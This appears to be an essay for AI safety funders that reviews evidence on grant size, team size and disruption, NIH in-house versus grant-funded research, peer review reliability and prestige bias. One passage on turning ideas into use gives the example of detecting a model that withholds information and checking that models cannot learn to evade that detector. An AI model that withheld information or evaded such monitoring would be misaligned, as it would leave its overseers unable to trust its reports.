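Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, infer how productive researchers believe they are without counting papers. They asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding. Someone who would give up much more presumably expects to do more with the money.

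In their model, a researcher's output is *αB*ᵞ*R*¹⁻ᵞ, where *B* is the budget, *R* is the time spent on research, *α* is the person's productivity and *γ* is the weight on money. Doubling both the budget and the time doubles output. Doubling only the budget multiplies output by 2ᵞ, so *γ* is the elasticity of output with respect to money when time is fixed. Returns to money diminish in the model because a larger grant doesn't give its leader more hours in the week. For about four researchers in five, *γ* was between 0.2 and 0.6. It was highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences, which fits Fortin and Currie's finding that chemists gained most from extra money. The diminishing returns are partly a result of the assumed formula, however, because it doesn't allow *γ* to exceed one.

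Bertolotti and colleagues also found that a researcher at the 90th percentile believed they were about 30 times as productive as one at the 10th, even after the model allowed for field and other characteristics. When the model reallocated the existing money and administrative duties within each broad field to produce as much research as possible, output rose by about 140 to 160 per cent, almost all of it from moving money. The same gain under the present allocation would take about 40 per cent more funding, partly because researchers with more guaranteed money would spend less time raising it.

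Surprisingly, the model's best allocation was about as unequal as the real one, and slightly less spread out in dollars. It mostly redirected money to different people rather than concentrating it or spreading it more widely. If that is right, funders lose more by backing the wrong people than by making grants of the wrong size.

The paper presents its estimates as plausible upper bounds. The survey uses hypothetical choices to measure professors' beliefs about themselves, and some professors may be overconfident. Because of the Matthew effect, today's ranking may also partly reflect earlier grants, which would make it a poor guide to the best use of new money.

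None of these studies varied grant size at random, which would be more informative than another correlation. Good Science Project suggests that the NIH randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which favours new investigators and people with only one grant, and compare the results over time. A funder would need about 400 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship as weak as the one Berg found between money and papers, but the Alignment Project made only 60.

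## Large teams, small teams and government laboratories

Studies of grant size usually measure papers and citations, but a funder may care more about whether research opens a new direction or gets used. The best-known evidence on new directions compares large and small teams, and some of the most direct evidence on practical use compares government laboratories with outside grantees.

Team size is different from grant size. A £5 million grant can pay for ten separate pairs of researchers, and a £50,000 grant can pay for one member of a team of forty. Studies of teams are therefore more useful for deciding how grantees should organise their work than for deciding how many grantees to fund.

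### Measuring new directions

Two papers with the same number of citations can influence a field in very different ways. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compares two physics papers. Per Bak and colleagues proposed a model of how some systems reach the verge of sudden change without outside control. Davis and colleagues cooled sodium atoms until they formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which the atoms behave like a single quantum object. Later papers usually cite Bak's model without the work it drew on, but they almost always cite Davis's experiment alongside its predecessors.

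Wu and colleagues measured this difference with the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had devised. For any paper, the index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its references, and twelve cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that later researchers cite the paper and ignore everything it built on. A score of −1 means that they always cite it together with its sources.

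*Nature* published the study in 2019. By then it covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, according to *Small Teams Disrupt*, a page by one of the study's authors. One software project counted as citing another if a core developer copied code from the second while working on the first.

In the 2017 version of the study, measured disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely to write a highly cited paper, but these papers usually developed ideas that were already prominent.

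Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own papers took longer to attract attention, so early citation counts tend to undervalue them. The sociologist John Walsh suggests in The Conversation that small teams take more chances because they have less money and fewer careers at stake.

Some of the pattern arises because small and large teams have different members and work on different topics. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for topic, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. But a scientist might write up a speculative idea with one colleague and join a team of twenty for a planned experiment. In that case the kind of work would determine the size of the team, and a funder who made teams smaller wouldn't get bolder ideas.

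Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several leading government agencies, small teams were as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write cautious proposals to please them, or that teams may be locked into the plan that was funded. Evans nevertheless advised funders to support many small, largely disconnected efforts, saying in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that "you need to act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank". The result on funded teams suggests that smaller grants would not be enough, and that funders might also have to let recipients change their plans.

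The pattern held in about 90 per cent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The data covered only journals, so the study is weakest on computer science, the discipline closest to AI safety.

### Missing references

If a database omits a paper's reference list, *B* and *R* are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score as long as anyone cites it. The paper in the example above would go from 0.2 to 1.

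*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) uses this flaw to challenge a different finding, Michael Park and colleagues' 2023 report that science had become less disruptive since 1945. In one large database, 97 per cent of the papers with a perfect score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work. If older records have more of these gaps, better record-keeping would look like a decline in disruptive science.

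Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline persists under their critics' own statistical model and is about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing.

*Nature* published both sides of the dispute in August 2026, and they still disagree. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, says correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline, although the published title says only that artefacts "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, Park's employer, says the decline remains large.

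Missing references could also distort comparisons of team size, since editorials and book reviews typically have one author and few references. But missing references can't explain the whole pattern, because *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) excluded every paper with fewer than five recorded references and the index still fell as teams grew.

### Long reference lists

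Huang and Xie think that large teams score lower mostly because their reference lists are longer. Suppose the paper in the example had reported the same research but also cited a popular methods paper. Three of the six later papers that cited only the new paper also cite the methods paper, as do 180 unrelated papers. *F* falls to 3, *B* rises to 5 and *R* rises to 192, so the index drops from 0.2 to −0.01.

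To test this explanation, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then had higher scores, whether Huang and Xie counted citations over two years or thirty. Deleting references also changes which earlier papers the index compares a paper with, so they present this as a check on the measure and make no claim about the effects of larger teams.

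Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, had already raised the same problem. They analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that team size had a very small effect, which turned positive once they controlled for the numbers of references and citations. They also criticised Wu and colleagues for ranking papers by percentile. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in the index can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking.

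Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, which is too short for small teams' work to be recognised. Using the same model, they also found that larger teams scored higher after five years, but smaller teams scored higher from about ten years onwards. This answers Petersen and colleagues well, but it doesn't explain why Huang and Xie found the opposite after thirty years.

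### A rival index

Huang and Xie then proposed a new measure that applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results, so a long reference list does not automatically lower a paper's score. They tested it on six sets of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. On the new measure, a recognised paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 79 per cent on the standard index. Average disruption on the new measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

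Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) objected in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that almost all important work counts as disruptive under the new measure. Davis's sodium experiment extended a result that another group had just achieved with rubidium, yet it scores +0.61 on the new measure, compared with −0.55 on the standard index. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new measure.

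A hypothetical paper shows why. Suppose 100 later papers cite it, and 90 of those also cite the landmark study it extends. Another 100 papers cite only the landmark. The paper also has nine obscure references, each cited by ten later papers, five of which are among the 90. The standard index is (10 − 90)/245, or −0.33, which correctly describes a paper that built on a landmark. The new measure gives −0.4 for the landmark but +0.86 for each obscure reference, so the average is +0.73. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can't produce a negative score, so a long list of minor references pushes the average up.

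Lin and colleagues also question the test on prize-winning papers. They found that the standard index identifies Nobel papers much better without its plus or minus sign, because Nobel papers are common at both extremes. Part of the new measure's success may therefore come from detecting importance rather than disruption.

| Analysis | Year | Measure | Adjustment | Larger teams are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
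| Wu and colleagues | 2019 | Standard index | Same author, topic | Less disruptive |
| Petersen and colleagues | 2024 | Standard index over 5 years | References, citations, year | Slightly more disruptive |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Standard index over 10 years or more | References, citations | Less disruptive |
| Huang and Xie | 2026 | Standard index | Equal reference lists | More disruptive |
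| Huang and Xie | 2026 | One reference at a time | None | More disruptive |
| Lin and colleagues | 2026 | Most negative 5% on the standard index | Same number of references | More often developing existing work |

The result in the last row shows only that, among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. It doesn't show that single authors are more disruptive, because large teams could produce more papers at both extremes, as Nobel winners do. Wu also co-wrote the original study and both replies. The claim that large teams are good at developing existing ideas has better support than the claim that small teams are better at opening new ones, so a funder shouldn't base a budget on the second claim alone.

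### Who leads within a team

How a team divides its work may matter as much as its size. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used 89,575 statements in which authors described what each of them had done. They counted as leaders the people who designed, directed or wrote up the research, and divided their number by team size. They call teams with a low ratio tall and teams with a high ratio flat. A ten-person team with two leaders has a ratio of 0.2, and one with six has a ratio of 0.6.

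Flat teams combined more unusual ideas and were less likely to develop existing ones. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in tall teams, and supporting members published more in flat ones. Xu and colleagues still found these differences when they compared the same person in different teams and allowed for team size, but they say the causes are unclear.

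The finding about developing existing ideas relies on the disputed disruption index, but the results on unusual combinations, citations and productivity don't. A bigger weakness is that Xu and colleagues used a machine-learning model to estimate the roles on 16.4 million papers, because most papers don't state who did what. The model's estimates of how flat a team was had a correlation of 0.66 with the real figures. Xu and colleagues found that teams had become more hierarchical since 1950, whereas *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses 150,817 papers that do state roles, found teams becoming flatter in every country it covered. The model may partly explain this difference, and the two studies probably also cover different periods.

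*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) measures hierarchy differently, by how long each member has been publishing. Flat teams also had more impact in its sample of 7.7 million teams from five disciplines.

If flat teams do produce more original work, a funder could make a large grant and still avoid some of the drawbacks of a large hierarchy. Resolution's plan to give several research directors wide freedom is a step toward a flatter team, but junior staff would also need a say in what to study. Such changes cost much less than replacing one large group with ten small ones.

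### NIH laboratories and outside grants

In *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues compared research in the NIH's own laboratories with research it funds elsewhere, mostly at universities. They linked 1,594 in-house projects and 97,054 external grants from 2009 to 2019 to 621,138 papers. They counted papers, citations, and citations from clinical articles such as trial reports.

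External grants produced more papers and citations per dollar. In-house projects produced more clinical citations per dollar after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for differences between the projects, but at best matched external grants before the adjustments. The in-house advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the adjustments were right.

One of these adjustments was propensity-score matching. Zheng and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely each project was to be in-house, given its topic, its length and its leader's past papers, grants and collaborators. They then paired each in-house project with the external grant from the same starting year that had the closest estimate. A university grant that closely resembles an in-house project is a fairer comparison than the average grant. Pairing each in-house project with four grants gave the same pattern.

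Matching can balance only the characteristics recorded in the data. NIH scientists work alongside the agency's Clinical Center, a 240-bed research hospital, while a university scientist with an identical publication record might not have a hospital nearby. The NIH can also hire people who already want their work to reach patients. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is part of the explanation but did not test it. They ruled out the explanation that in-house projects study people more and cells or animals less; among longer projects, the reverse was true.

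Shared funding and university subsidies make the costs of in-house and external research harder to compare. A reviewer of the first version of *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* pointed out that external papers often acknowledge several grants, which can make each grant look more productive than it was. Universities also cover some research costs themselves. When Zheng and colleagues increased the overheads on external grants by 30 per cent to reflect this, the external lead in papers and citations shrank but did not disappear, and the in-house lead in clinical citations grew. The subsidy is a cost to society but not to the NIH, so whether to count it depends on whose costs are being compared.

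Clinical citations typically take about seven years to build up, and the data end in 2020, so the clinical results mostly reflect the earlier projects. The results also measure average returns, not the return on additional spending. The NIH spent about $5 billion on its own laboratories in 2022 and $39 billion on outside research. Even if the average in-house dollar did more for medicine, an additional one might not, especially if the best people for such work already have jobs there.

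### What people did with the research

Clinical citations are indirect evidence, because a trial report may cite a paper merely as background. *The Real Returns on NIH's Intramural Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes more direct evidence from the NIH's licensing records. Between 1980 and 2021, the NIH issued more than 4,000 licences for inventions from its laboratories. These contributed to products with more than $133 billion in American sales, including Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Jeffrey Alexander and Rossana Zetina-Beale, who led the work, estimate that Gardasil and similar vaccines prevented more than 80,000 cases of cervical cancer in the United States from 2008 to 2019.

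These figures show that in-house research can reach the public, but not that it does so better than grant-funded research. Companies spent their own money turning the inventions into products, and the licensing records have no comparison group of outside researchers. The same article cites a study that linked NIH-funded research to every new drug approved in the United States from 2010 to 2016.

The records also show that sales can be a poor guide to usefulness. Companies most often licensed research tools, such as cell lines, reagents and animal models, to test possible drugs. One line of mouse cancer cells has been licensed more than 170 times. Yet research tools brought in only 7 per cent of the NIH's royalties, partly because companies usually pay a small flat fee for them and academics often pay nothing.

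### Ideas and their use in AI safety

AI safety has a similar gap between finding an idea and getting people to use it. Suppose two academics find a way to detect when a model is withholding information. They can publish after testing it on a small model. Before a developer relies on it, someone must test it on the strongest models, make it fast enough to run on millions of conversations, and check that models can't learn to evade it. This work is unlikely to produce another paper as good as the first, so a grant for the idea may not pay for it.

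The NIH comparison suggests that a funder's own researchers may be better placed to do some of this later work. UK AISI, for example, can choose staff who want to solve developers' practical problems and let them use its priority access to leading models. But AI safety has no equivalent of a clinical citation and no long record of in-house research, so a funder can't assume that its researchers would have as large an advantage as the NIH's, or any advantage at all. In-house researchers may also need official clearance before they publish, which would be a serious drawback if their findings embarrassed a company that the government wanted to please.

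A funder could make small grants for new ideas and then pay a larger team, inside or outside government, to test the most promising ones on advanced models. The second payment should go to whoever can get an idea into use, even if someone else thought of it. For some projects the most useful result will be a shared tool, such as software for testing models, whose maintainers will need money long after the paper comes out.

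## How well funders pick winners, and how far they follow prestige

A funder who pays for many ideas and then backs the most promising ones has to be able to identify them, and one who makes a few large grants from the start has to do so even earlier. The case for many smaller grants is strongest if nobody can tell which ideas are most promising.

Most of the evidence on whether reviewers can pick winners comes from the NIH. Its committees of scientists score each application, the NIH converts the score into a percentile (0 is best), and its institutes fund applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. Researchers can therefore compare the scores of funded applications with what the grants later produced.

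### What review scores predict

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores with later citations for 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants that the same committee judged in the same year, those scored ten points worse led to about 20 per cent fewer citations. Some of that gap could come from reviewers favouring famous applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway, so Li and Agha also controlled for each applicant's earlier papers, citations and grants, experience, gender and university's rank. The gap shrank only to 15 per cent, which suggests that reviewers learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's CV.

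The scores were better at predicting exceptional papers. A score ten points worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent and 14 per cent fewer patents, but the scores did not help screen out papers that hardly anyone cited. Lars Lefgren, co-author of the near-miss study of NIH grants, told Science News that grant reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

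A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and came close to the opposite conclusion. They dropped every grant with a score worse than the 20th percentile, because the NIH now rarely funds such applications, and kept 102,740. Among these, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. When one grant came from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores ranked the two correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

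Both results can be right. In Fang and colleagues' own data, each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant at the 15th percentile collected on average 96 fewer than a grant at the 5th. That is a large difference, given that the average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291. But the standard deviation was 574, so for any single grant, factors that reviewers couldn't foresee matter far more than the score. A funder who follows the scores can expect the same gain per grant whether it awards ten grants or a thousand, but the gain will be noticeable over a thousand, while luck will mostly determine the results of ten.

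The figure of 96 citations is probably too high. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, and their 15 per cent comes to about 43 citations for ten points. Two earlier studies, each of a single NIH institute, found no link. One covered only about 400 grants, too few to detect such a weak relationship, but the other covered 1,492, which was probably enough.

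Review scores also predict best at the very top. In Li and Agha's data, moving from the 10th percentile to the best possible score doubled the average number of papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent, while moving from the 30th to the 20th changed almost nothing. Fang and colleagues found that only grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than those with worse scores. So funders have some reason to trust reviewers' choice of the top one or two proposals in a hundred, and much less reason to care how they rank the next eighteen. That fits a budget with a few large grants for the clearest cases and roughly equal sums for many of the rest. However, the NIH studies measured citations, which may favour proposals on popular subjects.

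Neither study could follow rejected proposals, so neither shows what the NIH missed. NIH staff presumably made exceptions to fund the roughly 1 per cent of grants that scored worse than the 50th percentile. Those grants did better than their scores predicted, a small hint that staff who occasionally overrule reviewers may know something the panel doesn't. This is mildly encouraging for funders such as Coefficient Giving, whose staff choose most grants themselves, but the NIH staff were picking a few exceptions from a long list that reviewers had already scored.

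### How much reviewers agree

Scores can't predict much if they depend on who does the scoring. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real proposals. All the proposals had won funding, some at the first attempt and others after revision. The reviewers' scores showed no agreement, and the result depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

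Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, giving worse scores to proposals in which they had found more weaknesses. But reviewers differed in how many weaknesses led to a given score.

Discussion brought NIH grant reviewers closer to the rest of their own panel, but not to what another panel would decide. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, members of the same panel reached 0.67, but different panels that discussed the same proposals scored −0.05. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

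Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that Pier and colleagues had used only good proposals. Three people guessing heights by eye will rank a random crowd in much the same order, but they will disagree about a team of professional basketball players. Statisticians measure this kind of agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. If *τ*² is the variance between proposals, *σ*² is the variance among reviewers of the same proposal, and *n* reviewers' scores go into the average, then

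reliability = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Removing the weak proposals shrinks *τ*² but barely changes *σ*², so reliability falls even though the reviewers are no worse. Across 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the better-rated two thirds, reliability dropped to zero.

That explains part of what Pier and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. Erosheva and colleagues selected proposals using the same ratings whose agreement they then measured, which removes more of the differences between proposals than an independent selection would. If a separate panel of three had chosen the top 18 per cent, and scores follow a bell curve, one reviewer's reliability should fall from 0.34 to about 0.2. Pier and colleagues estimated it at zero, with a plausible range up to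 only 0.14. In another experiment, 412 scientists each judged three proposals from a set of 48 submitted to the NIH, half of them unfunded, and agreement was still low.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The table compares three of those funders, all of which fund health research, with the American results. The last two columns are calculated from the formula. Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability.

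| Proposals | Reliability of one reviewer | Average of three reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 funded NIH proposals (Pier and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2,076 NIH applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 72 other American biomedical applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 6 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.55 | 8 |
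| Kavli Trust (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Foundation Dam (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.40 | 14 |

Adding reviewers works, but it takes many more reviews. Eight reviewers for each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals would have meant about 800 reviews. Choosing reviewers more carefully seems to help little. Only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers being generally out of step with others, and reviewers whom the Norwegian funders picked for their expertise disagreed about 15 per cent more than panel members. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* likewise found that expertise made no difference to agreement about which proposals deserved money. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund more than 80 per cent of the weaker proposals but only about a third of the best ones.

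Suppose three reviewers' combined score has a reliability of 0.61, their shared opinion is right on average, quality follows a bell curve, and the funder funds the top-scoring tenth. About 54 per cent of the winners would belong in the true top tenth, against 10 per cent with a random draw. The winners' average quality would exceed the applicants' average by 78 per cent of the margin that perfect selection would give. Most of the mistakes would happen near the border. A proposal that only just belonged in the top tenth would have a one-in-three chance of funding, while a one-in-a-thousand proposal would have a 96 per cent chance.

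The last figure is the strongest support here for concentrating money on exceptional people, but it assumes that most reviewers will recognize an exceptional proposal. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) give reason to doubt this in *Choose Your Moments*, where they argue that averaging scores works against novel ideas because these are less likely to get consistently high marks. On a seven-point scale, a proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 3 loses to one with 6, 6 and 6, although two of the three reviewers prefer the first. If the most valuable safety research tends to divide reviewers, a funder who relies on average scores will miss it more often than the bell curve suggests.

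### Recognition that feeds on itself

Reviewers who can't easily judge a proposal may judge the applicant instead. This feeds the Matthew effect, which Robert Merton named in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Merton argued that scientists have too much to read, so they choose by the author's reputation. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* summarises his argument that two papers of equal merit then get unequal recognition. Extra recognition also brings money for staff and equipment, which produce more papers.

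Merton's theory predicts that scientists who win early will keep winning, but the same pattern would appear if some scientists were simply better. Separating the two explanations requires varying a scientist's reputation while holding the work constant.

Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang (2014) tested whether prestige itself attracts citations. They counted new citations to papers that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them as investigators, so the institute's money can't have improved the papers. After the appointment, these papers gained more citations than similar papers by scientists who weren't appointed, but the effect was small and soon faded. It was larger for papers of uncertain quality and for scientists who had been less eminent beforehand.

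An experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) found a much stronger effect of prestige. They asked more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known research associate. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the associate's. Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when they saw the laureate's name.

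Reputation is some evidence of quality, so a reviewer who can't check every step of a paper might sensibly lean on it a little. But these reviewers had the whole paper, and they still rejected it nearly three times as often under the lesser-known author's name as under the Nobel laureate's. Huber and colleagues tested only one paper. Most applicants' names will also matter less, because a Nobel Prize is about as strong a signal as exists.

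For computer science, the field closest to AI safety, the best evidence comes from Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017). At a conference on web search and data mining, they sent each submission to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by a factor of 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. So a paper with a 30 per cent chance of a favourable review when names were hidden would have about a 41 per cent chance if reviewers could see that its author was famous, and 47 per cent if they could see that the author worked at a top company.

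Many conferences hide names from reviewers, but this is harder with grants because funders usually want to know whether the applicant can do the work. The NIH, for example, asks its reviewers to consider the investigator's skill and the research environment. Some of what looks like prestige bias in grant decisions therefore comes from reviewers following instructions, but the grants they award still help recipients build the record that wins later grants.

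### What an early grant does to a career

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied how winning an early grant affected researchers' careers in the Netherlands. The Dutch research council ranks applicants who have recently finished a PhD and gives €250,000 grants to those above a strict cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the line should have had similar careers, but their careers differed.

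| Later career | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won it | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. That is 40 per cent of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants in the competition. Winning the first grant helped applicants get more money, but Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in papers, citations or a combined index of the two.

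Discouragement among the losers accounts for some of the gap. Of the narrow losers who applied for the mid-career grant, a quarter won it, compared with 44 per cent of the narrow winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent would have won, so their lower application rate explains a little under a third of the gap. The rest could come from reviewers giving credit for the earlier award, or from funded researchers having time to write better proposals.

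Results were similar for early-career medical researchers in Britain. According to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winning a grant raised their later research income but made no other difference overall, though women did gain more citations and influence if they won.

The Dutch case may be extreme, though. Researchers later repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of early winners and 15 per cent of early losers won a later grant, but near the cut-off the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, a gap that chance might explain. In their statistical model of all applicants, earlier winners applied again more often but did not get better scores when they did. If so, a funder can reduce the Matthew effect cheaply by telling applicants who narrowly missed out how close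 they came and encouraging them to try again. Some funders also settle close cases by lottery, which at least makes it clear to later reviewers that luck played a part.

The American evidence seems at first to contradict the Dutch evidence. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH grants, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed. Those who missed were about 13 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH system within ten years. But in the first five years, those who stayed published about as many papers as the winners with less NIH money, and 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the top 5 per cent in their field, against 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers.

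Wang and colleagues suggest that failure made the survivors stronger. Another possible explanation is that the weaker losers gave up, leaving a stronger group behind. The team tested this by removing the least successful winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the surviving losers still did better than the remaining winners.

The six-funder study gives a reason to doubt that test. Perhaps losers reapply only if their research is going well, while winners reapply either way. In that case, removing a few weak winners won't make the groups alike, because there may be too few strong winners to match the strong losers. When the researchers counted everyone near the cut-off, including people who never reapplied, winners and losers had about the same citation impact. Selection therefore explains the result better than the benefits of failure do, so the result doesn't justify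 rejecting young applicants to help them.

On this reading, the Dutch and American studies agree about most of what matters to a funder. Among applicants near the cut-off, winning did little for a researcher's measurable output, but losing pushed some people out of the field who had looked as good as the winners beforehand. That favours spreading money among early-career researchers, where an extra modest grant may keep somebody in the field. It is much weaker evidence about large grants to established groups, which no study of narrow winners covers. A past grant is also poor evidence of merit when the decision was close, so a funder who treats it as a qualification rewards the same luck twice.

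Such advantages can add up over time. *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021) describes similar patterns in Denmark, the United States, Britain, Quebec and China, where roughly a tenth of researchers and institutions receive 40 per cent of the money, and 20 to 25 per cent receive 70 to 80 per cent of it. These totals can't show how much of the concentration is due to luck, talent or the cost of different subjects.

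Research topics can have prestige too. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) draws on interviews with ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Some worked in centres that a private foundation had funded for ten years, and others worked in an ordinary department that struggled for money. Even the well-funded scientists said that their good fortune came partly from working on topics that the big funders liked. Ten interviews prove little about Danish science, but this account is more credible because people seldom play down their own merit without cause.

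### Famous institutions

Reviewers often treat a well-known university as a sign of a good applicant, and researchers at prestigious universities do publish more. Aaron Clauset, Samuel Way, Daniel Larremore and colleagues have spent several years studying why.

A 2019 study covered 2,453 early-career computer scientists at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. To test whether prestigious departments simply hired more talented people, the researchers matched people with similar records and followed them from five years before their first faculty job to five years after it. The prestige of the new department predicted how much they went on to publish, but the prestige of the place where they had trained didn't. The working environment explained more of the difference in output than hiring and keeping more productive people did. Where people trained still affected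 how often others cited them, as Merton would expect.

Sam Zhang, Hunter Wapman, Larremore and Clauset (2022) then examined why working at a prestigious university makes professors more productive. Using data on 78,802 faculty members at 262 American universities, they found that the main reason was labour. Prestigious universities have more funded graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so their professors lead larger groups and put their names on more papers. The advantage appeared mainly in subjects where groups publish together. The number of papers that professors wrote without members of their group rose little with prestige, and group members were not much more productive at prestigious universities.

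A long publication list may therefore partly reflect how many assistants a professor has. Suppose one professor publishes twelve papers a year with eight assistants, and another publishes five with three. The first publishes more than twice as many papers, but the second publishes slightly more per assistant, 1.67 compared with 1.5. Paying for two more assistants might achieve as much in the second group as in the first. The studies don't show that it would, because they compare average output and nobody assigned the assistants at random. They also count papers without measuring their quality. A famous university may still offer something that matters for AI safety, such as a secure computing cluster or colleagues who already work on the subject, but a funder can check for those directly.

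Funding schemes that aim for excellence often follow existing rankings. Germany's Excellence Initiative gave extra money to selected universities, and *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* cites a finding that the great majority of them already held leading or average positions. Few moved up or down the ranking of highly cited research afterwards. The scheme may have raised standards a little everywhere, but it created few new leaders.

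### Who knows whom in AI safety

There is little evidence from AI safety beyond funders' descriptions of how they choose and a few prominent grants. There seem to be no published review scores to compare with later results, no studies comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and no experiments in which reviewers saw the same proposal under different applicants' names.

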